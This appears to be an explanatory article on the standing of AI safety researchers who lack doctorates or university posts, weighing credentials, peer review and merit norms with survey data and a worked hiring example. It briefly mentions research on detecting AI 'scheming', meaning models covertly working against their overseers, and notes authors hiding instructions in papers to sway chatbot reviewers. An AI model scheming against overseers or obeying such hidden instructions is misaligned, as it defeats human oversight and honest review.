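# The standing of AI safety researchers without doctorates or academic appointments

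## Who does AI safety research without a doctorate or university post

AI safety research studies how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Much of it happens at companies, nonprofits and government bodies, and many of the people who do it lack a doctorate, a university post, or both. People disagree about how much this should affect a researcher's standing, meaning how far others consider that person worth reading, funding, hiring or relying on. Some look to credentials and scrutiny by academic experts when deciding whom to trust, while others think only the work should count.

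Joseph Bloom, who lists no doctorate, runs the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. His team studies how to monitor and audit those systems, and how to catch them "scheming", or covertly working against the people who oversee them. Bloom says he studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, a double degree according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. In a profile from when he worked independently, he wrote that he had spent two years as a data scientist at a proteomics startup before turning to AI safety.

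In July 2023 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave Bloom a grant of $25,000. He had been an independent researcher for six months, and the money paid for six more, according to *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. In his progress report on Manifund, a website through which donors fund individual projects, Bloom wrote that he had published two posts on an internet forum, neither particularly popular, and that he did not think he had advanced the field much. He had since switched to a newer technique for finding readable concepts inside a neural network. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supervised this work through MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Bloom later co-founded a nonprofit, Decode Research, and then joined the institute.

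### Four groups that overlap

In 2023 Bloom had no doctorate, no academic appointment (a research post at a university) and no employer. He now has an employer, but still no doctorate or academic appointment. People who argue about "researchers without credentials" often fail to distinguish between these three things.

Some AI safety researchers have no doctorate, and Chris Olah has no undergraduate degree either. He has still had institutional affiliations, since he worked at Google Brain, led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

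Others have a doctorate in a different field. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has a PhD in physics. So does Steven Byrnes, whose Berkeley dissertation covered solar cells, laser physics and physical chemistry. Byrnes now works on the safety of human-level AI, mostly through neuroscience. A physics PhD is much weaker evidence of someone's judgment on AI than of their ability to complete a long research project.

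Some AI safety researchers with a doctorate in a relevant field work outside universities. Ethan Perez was finishing a machine learning PhD at New York University when he gave an interview for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, and he now works at Anthropic.

Another group has no institution at all. John Wentworth worked as a data scientist for five years, quit his startup job in 2018 and went on to study abstraction and AI safety on a philanthropic grant. Byrnes left his last university post, at Harvard, in 2015. He began his safety research in March 2021, also on grant funding, and later joined Astera, his present employer. He has therefore belonged to three of the four groups at different times.

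Requiring a PhD excludes Olah but not Byrnes, whereas in 2021 requiring an employer would have excluded Byrnes but not Olah. Doctoral students do not fit neatly into either group, because they have a university affiliation but not yet a doctorate.

### Why the field grew outside universities

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, to his work. A few established academics took up the subject. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about it in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. But until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the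 University of Montreal. Someone who wanted to work on it in the 2000s had very few departments to apply to.

The early work appeared mostly on the internet. Alignment researchers gathered on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and its failures, which later gained a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must first earn the trust of existing members, typically by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient.

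Money came from philanthropists who were willing to pay individuals directly. They were often connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and that took up AI risk early. Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists grants of $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of alignment and $41,337 to Nuño Sempere for independent research on forecasting. It also lists up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo to do a PhD, so the fund was evidently not opposed to universities. The sums have since grown considerably. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

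Companies also drew people interested in alignment away from universities. In the early 2010s DeepMind could offer them more computing power and research time than a university could. The gap has since widened, because training a leading model now takes a cluster of chips that no computer science department can afford, and outsiders often cannot inspect the internals of the models that companies build. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also emerged, offering something like academic freedom with a faster pace. Critics say this has made the field insular.

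Research fellowships came last. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, which had about five participants, all nominated from an introductory course. By January 2026 the programme had supported over 500 researchers (MATS, 2026). Fellows that summer were to spend twelve weeks on a project with a mentor, and a research manager would check on their progress. They write a research plan, present a poster at a symposium and can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which about three quarters of them get. In its call for the autumn cohort, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, and said it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook". Companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months, has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and requires neither a PhD nor published papers.

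*What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, suggests that universities still matter to the field despite this history. The students mapped who had written papers with whom across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Universities were the most central institutions in the network, and the leading AI companies were surprisingly closed off. The students were still asking readers to check their data. The network also leaves out work that appeared only as forum posts, which is where unaffiliated researchers publish much of their work.

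### What the figures on education cover

The best figures on researchers' education come from MATS. Its winter 2023-24 cohort, which included Bloom, had 63 scholars. Of these, 10% had a doctorate, about 18% were working towards one, about 30% had a master's degree or were studying for it, 38% had a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and 3% had no college education.

Kidd gave newer numbers in January 2026 on the interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that about 15% of fellows have a PhD and 20% have no bachelor's degree, mostly because they are still undergraduates. The median fellow is 27. The remaining 65% or so have a bachelor's or master's degree, and some of them are presumably partway through a doctorate. The share with a PhD may have risen a little since 2024, but these are round numbers given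 in conversation, and Kidd did not say which cohorts they covered.

There are also figures for everyone who applied, a much larger group. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers five cohorts, from summer 2024 (6.0) to summer 2026 (10.0):

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
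| 7.0 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% |

MATS concluded from these numbers that its applicants are slowly becoming less formally credentialed, but that looks wrong because the doctoral share rose in every cohort until the last, while the bachelor's share fell or held level. The drop from 28% to 8% is probably an artefact of missing data, because the shares for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, compared with 98% or more in earlier cohorts. MATS also changed its application process that year. It is also unclear whether "doctoral" includes current students or only people who have finished a doctorate, so it is risky to compare the table with Kidd's 15% and infer that MATS prefers applicants without PhDs.

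Even reliable figures from MATS would cover only one route into the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Both numbers are probably too low now, since Kidd said in the same interview that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows. They are younger than the people who run research teams, and some will take a doctorate later. MATS figures also leave out people who went straight from a PhD into a company or never left a university.

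Older evidence on working researchers conflicts, and the samples are so small that the results depend almost entirely on who is included. *How to become an AI safety researcher* is based on interviews with eleven people and warns that they are not a random sample. Three had dropped out of PhD programmes, and almost all the others had a doctorate or were doing one. A reader replied with a count from staff pages and LinkedIn profiles. One in eight research staff at Redwood Research had at least started a PhD, as had five of eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center.

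A larger survey had the same problem. In 2024 the company AE Studio questioned about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One critic argued that this method would attract junior people on the edge of the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Both could be right, since someone with a grant and a year's experience can still be junior. Nobody seems to have counted degrees across the whole field.

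### How research gets checked, and what a credential is

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a submitted paper to several researchers in the same area, who usually work unpaid. They critique the paper and recommend whether to accept it, and an editor or committee decides. In single-blind review, the reviewers see the authors' names but stay anonymous themselves. In double-blind review, the authors are anonymous too, so in principle a reviewer cannot tell a professor's paper from one by somebody with no institution. Outside academia, MATS uses double-blind review of fellows' work, together with the mentor's endorsement, to decide who gets an extension.

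A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, usually on the arXiv server. It may pass review later, fail it, or never go through it. Researchers across machine learning publish this way, mainly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and by then most interested people have already read the paper. Forum posts are less formal and have no appointed reviewers, though readers can vote and comment. Bloom's output in 2023 consisted of forum posts, although Nanda expects the people he supervises to turn their work into academic papers.

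Three things can count in a researcher's favor before anyone reads the work closely. A credential is a formal qualification, chiefly a doctorate, which examiners award once and which lasts for life. An affiliation is the institution named beside an author, and it ends with the job. A track record is what the person has already produced and how well it has held up. While he was independent, Bloom was one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular software package for studying the insides of language models, so he had a track record but no affiliation. He later gained an affiliation through the UK institute, with no change in his credentials.

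Fellowships do not fit neatly under any of these headings. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS gives its fellows credibility but "not formal accreditation". They have passed a demanding selection, and they leave with a reference from a senior researcher and usually a paper. A grant can also give credibility. Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays people to pursue their own projects instead of going to college. He said in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that it is much easier to do unusual things once a third party has vouched for you, and that the adults around him became supportive only once he had the $100,000.

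## The case for relying on credentials and academic vetting

A third party's endorsement, like the fellowship that reassured the adults around Olah, matters most to people who cannot judge the work themselves. That includes most people who have to make decisions about AI safety research. A civil servant choosing an adviser can seldom check a claim about the inside of a neural network, and neither can most donors. Supporters of credentials and academic vetting (scrutiny by academic experts, through peer review, thesis examination or appointment) think outsiders can use these to decide whom to believe. Some also think that doctoral training produces better researchers, or that academic review catches mistakes that a close community misses. Evidence for one of these three claims does little to support the others.

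### Whom an outsider should believe

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two apparent experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none firm enough to settle the matter. Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a large body of true beliefs about a subject and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. A diploma doesn't make anyone an expert on this definition. It can only be evidence that someone is one, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

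- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", who rate the experts, including any formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

*Expertise and public policy*, the Parliament of Australia's guide for legislators, suggests five questions for people who lack the technical knowledge to judge a claim. The questions match Goldman's list almost exactly.

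A doctorate belongs under the third heading because it is established authorities who certify that a candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows what they take to be the basic facts. Goldman points out that this makes a credential partly a form of agreement, since examiners pass people who accept the foundations of the subject as they see them. A doctorate reveals little about someone's biases. It also isn't a track record in Goldman's sense, a history of being right about questions whose answers a novice could later check. In his example, ordinary people can't work out in advance whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know.

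Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he uses them to support relying on credentials. If people who have proved their expertise by being right train others, the trainees probably have similar knowledge and methods, even if they have no record of their own yet. This is a good reason to trust someone with a new doctorate in machine learning on whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but less reason to trust them on how an AI system far more capable than humans would behave, because their teachers have no record of being right about that either.

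The doctorate may also be in an unrelated subject. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, addresses this by ranking expertise in eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists with a PhD in another field, outside scientists with a relevant skill (such as a statistician checking a study's statistics), and people with a PhD in the field itself. The top three levels are researchers who regularly publish in the field's peer-reviewed journals, those whose findings other experts build on, and the field's leaders. The weight their testimony deserves rises especially steeply over these three levels.

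Their physics doctorates alone would put Kidd and Byrnes on the third step for AI, or the fourth on a question where their mathematics helps. Olah, judged the same way, would be on the first. But the top three steps depend on publications, citations and methods that other people have adopted, and a person can have all of those without a degree. Anderson therefore deals with the problem of the irrelevant doctorate by giving most of the weight to continuing scrutiny by peers. This helps Olah more than it helps someone who publishes only on forums. Anderson counts it as a sign of irresponsibility to fail to submit research to peer-reviewed journals, or to take ideas to the press or politicians before putting them to experts.

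Her test case was climate change, where a layperson can quickly find surveys of the scientific literature and a clear consensus online. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment where experts have not yet reached a consensus. That advice is sensible for a reader, but an official who has to decide this year whether to fund a safety project can't follow it.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) doubts that such criteria help in the cases where people most need them. Long-running disputes usually have well-credentialed people on both sides. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign against climate science. Novices may struggle to discount such figures for speaking outside their field, because deciding where one field ends and another begins also takes expertise. Levy thinks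 that credentials only extend trust people already have in an institution to those it vouches for. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they certify, and by the same reasoning someone who trusts MATS will trust a reference from one of its mentors. Neither has an independent reason to think the other is wrong.

The history of AI safety supports Levy's point. An outsider who judged the subject by counting professors when Bostrom and Russell were exceptions would have dismissed it. The same outsider might hesitate to dismiss it now, since Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in academia. The count changed a lot in a few years, so it was a poor guide either then or now.

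Levy thinks people already use credentials about as well as they can, and that the remedy is to build institutions whose approval tracks reliability more closely, rather than to ignore credentials. His argument also doesn't challenge their use in everyday cases, where experts mostly agree and universities teach the subject well. In those cases, a doctorate is an easily checked and fairly good sign that its holder knows the basics, though it adds less once a competent reader has examined the person's work.

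### Whether a doctorate makes better researchers

In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, the sociologist Harry Collins says that access to a specialized field's tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that practitioners pick up from each other, separates people who can contribute to the field from those who can't. A doctorate is one way to get several years of that access.

Adam Gleave makes this argument for AI safety in particular in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. Gleave has a PhD from Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research. He thinks one of the field's main shortages is of "research leads", people who come up with research ideas, choose among them and decide how to respond to the results.

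Feedback is central to his case. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week gets about 25 verdicts in the time someone working alone takes to test one idea. The student also hears the reasoning behind each verdict, and can compare the adviser's judgment with that of other professors and older students. Funding lasts three to five years, long enough to try two or more risky research programs. Because students have to publish, they also learn to write for machine learning researchers who don't read LessWrong.

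He thinks the alternatives usually offer less. Independent researchers avoid the bad incentives of universities and companies, but by default they work alone and without a mentor. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are not enough. Companies often set research directions from the top, which leaves junior staff little chance to practice choosing their own. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, aimed partly at people who have just finished a program like MATS, also concludes that a doctorate is often better than independent research.

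Gleave concedes that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety. He says someone who wants to be very good at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team, and a PhD is of limited use in communications, operations or project management. Even for future research leads, he thinks the choice of institution matters enormously. He would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. He also says that working alone may be only a small disadvantage in fields where experiments give quick answers, such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Bloom worked in that field, with Nanda as a mentor, so his case is weak evidence against Gleave's view.

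The most concrete evidence comes from Gleave's replies to readers, where he says that a PhD trains people to compare a new method with a simple existing one, repeat an experiment from several random starting points, and report how uncertain the result is. He often finds these habits missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored by an experienced researcher. If he is right, some published findings in the field may be flukes. But close mentoring apparently prevents the problem just as well, so his observation is better evidence for apprenticeship than for doctorates. It is also one person's impression, which could be checked fairly easily against a sample of papers.

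One reader objected that many PhD programs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that some laboratories do this and told students to question an adviser's current students before accepting a place. But he said most of the people he had seen work under flawed advisers turned out to be fine researchers, and added that the admissions process might explain much of this.

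That admission weakens the training argument more than anything his critics wrote. Good departments choose people who already have research experience and strong references, and many of them would probably have done well anywhere. Gleave observes that most research leads at companies seem to have PhDs, but the same would be true if departments were good at spotting talent and the degree taught nothing. The counterexamples are also weak evidence. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* mentions that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic don't have one, which shows that people can succeed without a doctorate but not how many tried and failed. A better test would compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one, but Gleave offers no such comparison.

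People with doctorates may be more capable because departments admit capable people or because they train them well. The difference should matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate. It matters much less to an employer or official who only wants to know whether to trust someone, because if departments admit the right people, a doctorate is informative even if its holder learned nothing there.

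The other large drawback is the time that training takes. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, and says the investment looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, within that time. If it is ten years away, he says, a person would still have five years to use the training. A reader replied that people confuse "within ten years" with "in about ten years", and that if transformative AI could arrive at any point in the decade, it might well come before the student graduates. Another reader answered that research need not be useful in every scenario, and that tripling its quality could justify spending half the available time on training.

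The figures in that exchange imply a break-even point. Suppose transformative AI arrives in *T* years. Someone who starts work today does *T* years' worth of research. Someone who first trains for five years, and then does work of three times the value, does the equivalent of 3(*T* − 5) years. The two are equal when *T* is 7.5, so the doctorate is worthwhile only if AI takes longer than that. If training only doubles the value of the work, the break-even point is ten years. Both results depend on the multiplier, which is a guess.

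It also assumes that doctoral research contributes nothing, which is too harsh on students who write their theses about AI safety but may be about right for others. One reader with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience estimated that developing and evaluating research programs usually takes less than 1% of a student's time. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* puts more weight on personal fit, and warns that starting a PhD before checking whether one can go straight into the work looks like a mistake.

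Academic incentives may also steer students toward the wrong problems. Gleave agrees almost entirely. He says a PhD teaches people to predict whether a project will work but does "very little" to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety, and that academic rewards are mostly unrelated to real-world impact. He recommends finding a department where other people care about alignment, or compensating through safety conferences and internships. For a funder, this means a doctorate is some evidence that an applicant will do a study properly, but hardly any evidence that the study is worth doing.

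### What outside critics catch

The remaining argument concerns communities more than individuals. Transformer describes a field whose members share funders, offices, friends and sometimes partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired several researchers from the companies that build such models, and has also hired from organizations tied to effective altruism. People in a network like this can work together quickly, but they can also mistake agreement among friends for confirmation.

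Goldman's paper explains exactly when agreement is worth something. Suppose that one expert, X, believes a claim H. The strength of this evidence depends on how much likelier X would be to believe H if it were true than if it were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds on H by a further ratio:

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is true})}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is false})}$$

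If Y always agrees with X, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right, and neither is the agreement of a thousand others who do the same. This is also true if Y agrees 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right and 40% when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right.

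Critics inside the field think that some claims have gained acceptance on forums without anyone defending them rigorously. In their account, a post gives an intuitive reason for believing a claim, and readers decide that it is worth looking into. Later readers see many people discussing it and infer that it must be fairly plausible. Eventually researchers build projects on it. A false claim could spread just as easily, since people can nearly always find an intuition in its favor.

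People who want more AI safety work to go through peer review argue that votes and comments can't easily replace it. Anyone with an account can vote, whereas an editor picks reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. A commenter can't block publication, so an author may ignore a serious objection. If the two argue for several rounds without settling it, the post stays up and few people read to the bottom of the thread. Most voters also share the community's assumptions already, so a high score may mean only that the post fits those assumptions. Defenders of peer review admit that it is slow and tiresome, but they think careful checking has to be, and that any replacement would be too at some stage.

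There are some signs that outside reviewers would catch problems. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. A reviewer from that field could have pointed to the earlier work. Another group criticized research on "scheming", the behavior that Bloom's team tries to detect, and compared it with the ape language studies of about fifty years ago, whose researchers were too ready to see what they hoped for. The group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and that people worried about rogue AI may over-interpret ambiguous behavior. This gives readers a reason to want the results checked by someone who doesn't share that worry, though it doesn't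 show that any particular result is wrong.

Working for a company doesn't provide that check. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that when staff outside the research team reviewed papers, they commented mostly on how the work would look, not on whether it was sound. Another former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

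Academic review also has serious faults. Reviewers in computer science are overworked, and some now have ChatGPT write their reviews. The International Conference on Machine Learning has condemned this practice, and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favorable review from a chatbot. A reviewer who hasn't read the paper adds no more evidence than one of Goldman's blind followers. Transformer also credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, quick and good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues. By Goldman's reasoning, a commenter who looks hard for flaws and finds none adds evidence, wherever the comment appears.

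Whole disciplines can share a bias. Goldman warns that researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to win funding, and he cites a critique of the mental health profession, where many people have credentials but their real expertise is in doubt. Academics who thought alignment was fringe also shared assumptions, and those assumptions alone might have led them to reject an alignment paper in review.

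A doctorate doesn't take anyone out of the network, either. Perez has one and works at Anthropic. A panel made up entirely of people with PhDs could still have the same employers, funders and friends. So the argument from insularity gives little support to preferring researchers with doctorates. It supports sending work to critics outside the network, which a researcher with no degree can do by submitting a paper to a conference, though many don't try. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, reported in 2023 that non-academic safety researchers gave him three reasons for staying away: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

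Without credentials or outside review, people often rely on personal acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to deal with somebody he already knows. Critics of credentials usually want others to judge the work itself, but a busy person may go by friendship instead, and a talented stranger could do worse under that system than under one that requires a diploma.

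Credentials and academic vetting can also affect whether outsiders trust the field. Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and long training have earned scientists much of the public's confidence, and cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults trusted scientists to act in the public interest. The survey doesn't show that peer review is the reason. But leaders of the House Science Committee did complain in a 2023 letter about the lack of peer review in AI safety research.

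The hardest problem for this view is the field's history. If everyone had waited for peer-reviewed papers before taking AI risk seriously, hardly anyone would have written them. Defenders of academic vetting answer that investigating a claim is different from relying on it. In their view, researchers should read unreviewed work that would be important if true and try to turn it into papers that can survive hostile reviewers, while officials should wait for those papers. This division of labor would have let the early work go ahead, but someone still had to fund it before any reviewer had approved it. In practice, the funding came from donors willing to bet on people without the usual credentials.

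## The case for judging the work and not its author

Donors who fund people without the usual credentials need another way to judge them, and many people in AI safety think donors should look at the work itself. They follow a merit norm, the rule that readers should judge research by its content and not by who wrote it. Under this norm, lacking a doctorate, a university post or an employer does not count against a researcher's work, because it does not make a claim false.

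Newcomers to the field hear this argument early. A course handout, apparently from 2022, advises students to put skills first. In a passage that seems to come from the course organizers, it describes machine learning and alignment as "unusually meritocratic" and adds that skilled people can do very well "even without credentials". The handout also reprints part of Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, which is more cautious. Gleave thinks, as in his case for the PhD, that people need long training under experienced researchers before they can direct research.

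### Merton's universalism

The best-known statement of the norm is in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought scientists hold each other to. One of them, universalism, requires scientists to test every claim against "preestablished impersonal criteria", chiefly whether it fits observation and what they already know. The author's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities don't count. One of Merton's examples is the Haber process for making ammonia, which no Nazi race law could invalidate.

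Universalism also applies to careers. Merton thought that keeping people out of science for any reason except lack of competence holds back knowledge. He tells the story of John Graunt, a London tradesman who did early statistical work on the city's deaths. When some members of the Royal Society wanted to keep Graunt out, King Charles II reproved them and told them to admit at once any more such tradesmen they found.

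Merton only partly supports the case against degree requirements. His list of irrelevant attributes doesn't include qualifications, and he allows scientists to exclude people for lack of competence. A doctorate may be evidence of competence. So universalism forbids a reviewer to reject a claim because its author has no doctorate, but whether an employer may ask for one depends on how well the degree tracks ability. A university post is probably a worse guide to ability than a degree, because it also depends on how many posts there are.

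Hillmert (2021), in *The "Normative Structure" of Social Science*, adds that Merton's universalism came more from a worry that science would fail to use the best people available than from a concern for justice. On that reasoning, a credential requirement is wrong if it makes science lose more knowledge than it saves. Merton's argument would allow some kind of filter if reading every submission took up more research time than the missed discoveries were worth.

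Merton also knew that scientists break the norm. In 1914, 93 German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto that set off a public quarrel, in which researchers on each side accused those on the other of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton thought these accusations showed that scientists still believed in the norm, since nationalist bias is shameful only to people who believe in universalism. Critics have asked whether he was describing an ideal or how scientists behave. Hillmert finds that nearly everyone in the social sciences accepts equal opportunity as a goal, but that women and minorities are still at a disadvantage and researchers get very unequal resources from their institutions. The norm's popularity is therefore poor evidence that reviewers follow it.

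### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Under Merton's norm, readers ignore who is speaking. This seems to discard evidence if experts are right more often than other people, but Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, uses probability theory to explain why the loss can be close to zero.

Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. Someone who hears only the claims might reasonably think the geologist 90% likely to be right and the teenager 10%. If both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist keeps a minor advantage at best. But if one speaker gives a strong argument and another gives a weak one, learning that they have the same credentials doesn't make the weak argument any stronger.

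Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%, but someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%. Learning that it is also night doesn't change the second estimate, because the night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler, which in probability terms "screens off" the night.

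Expert opinion has the same structure in his account. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. Once a reader knows the arguments, the expert's belief adds nothing:

$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument},\ \text{expert belief}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

Yudkowsky sets several limits on judging an argument apart from its author. The speaker's authority matters a great deal when the reader can't follow the argument, as is the case for most of the officials and donors who rely on signs of expertise like Goldman's. Even a capable reader can't ignore authority completely, because an expert is more likely to know about opposing evidence that the argument leaves out. Some steps also rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. Yudkowsky says it is reasonable to give slightly more weight to a statement about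 probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from Yudkowsky. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, Jaynes's authority didn't matter because the algebra was enough to show the error.

In the first comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that full technical cases are very rare. Few fields have a large audience able to follow them, and people often present only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually defer too much when they can partly evaluate an argument. He gave global warming as an exception, because so much evidence bears on it that readers would do even worse evaluating the arguments themselves than choosing whom to trust. A commenter in 2024 thought people now usually defer too little, because popular cranks are often better debaters than experts and their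 audiences overestimate how much they understand. A reader who checks only part of an argument may also miss a flaw that ruins it.

How much judging the work alone helps researchers without credentials depends on what they produce. A mathematical proof contains almost everything needed to check it, so a competent reader has little reason to ask who wrote it. Readers of an experimental paper can't see the runs that the author left out or the bugs in the code, so they have to trust the author's care and honesty unless the code and data are public. No calculation can settle an argument about how a very powerful future AI would behave, so readers rely heavily on their own sense of what is plausible. The author's authority could matter more there, though a doctorate gives someone little authority on such questions.

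### An invented example: 100 applicants

Yudkowsky's argument is about whether to believe a claim. An employer or funder has to predict what a person will do next, and good past work doesn't make a degree irrelevant to that prediction in the same way. Ability helps people both earn doctorates and do well on a test of their work. The test result is an imperfect sign of ability, so the degree can still add information.

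Suppose that 100 people apply for a research job and 20 of them are capable of it. Of the capable applicants, 60% have a doctorate, as do 20% of the other 80 applicants. That makes 28 applicants with doctorates, of whom 12 are capable, and 72 without, of whom 8 are capable. The employer sets a work test, which 80% of the capable applicants and 10% of the others pass, whether or not they have a doctorate. Any fractional numbers of people below are averages.

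| Group | Capable | Not capable | Chance of being capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a doctorate | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| All without | 8 | 64 | 11% |
| Passed, with a doctorate | 9.6 | 1.6 | 86% |
| Passed, without | 6.4 | 6.4 | 50% |

An applicant who passes the test is much more likely to be capable than before, but a doctorate is still relevant. A capable applicant is eight times as likely to pass as one who isn't capable, so passing multiplies anyone's odds of being capable by eight. The odds rise from 12:16 to 6:1 for people with doctorates and from 8:64 to 1:1 for people without. The first group's odds are six times as high both before and after the test, and the gap between the two groups' probabilities of being capable grows slightly, from 32 percentage points to 36.

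The gap in percentages nearly closes only when the test is so accurate that both groups get close to 100%:

| Capable applicants who pass | Others who pass | Chance with a doctorate | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 86% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 88% | 56% |
| 80% | 1% | 98% | 91% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% |

A test for applicants without doctorates has to reject almost all of those who aren't capable, because there are many of them and some pass by luck. Passing every capable applicant barely helps if the test can't do this. A short interview or one promising forum post probably isn't enough, but several years of work that other people have checked might be.

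The same numbers also give the merit norm some support. Someone without a doctorate who passes the test has a 50% chance of being capable, compared with 43% for someone with a doctorate who hasn't taken it and 14% for someone with a doctorate who failed it. An employer who could see only the test result or whether the applicant has a doctorate should choose the test result. An employer who refused to consider anyone without a doctorate would lose 8 of the 20 capable applicants before the test began.

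This depends on rates that nobody seems to have measured in AI safety. If doctorates were equally common among capable applicants and the rest, a degree would carry no information about ability. The example also assumes that a degree doesn't help anyone pass, which would be false if familiarity with academic conventions raised scores or if graders could see applicants' CVs.

### The cost of reading and the problem of opaque judges

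Judging the work takes time. In the example, testing the 28 people with doctorates finds 9.6 capable ones, or about one for every three tests. Testing the other 72 finds 6.4 more, or about one for every eleven. An employer who had time for only 30 tests would start with the people with doctorates, even without any prejudice against the others. Hillmert makes a related point about academic disciplines split by internal conflict, where one side may put itself at a disadvantage by following burdensome procedures that apply the same standards to everyone while its rivals don't.

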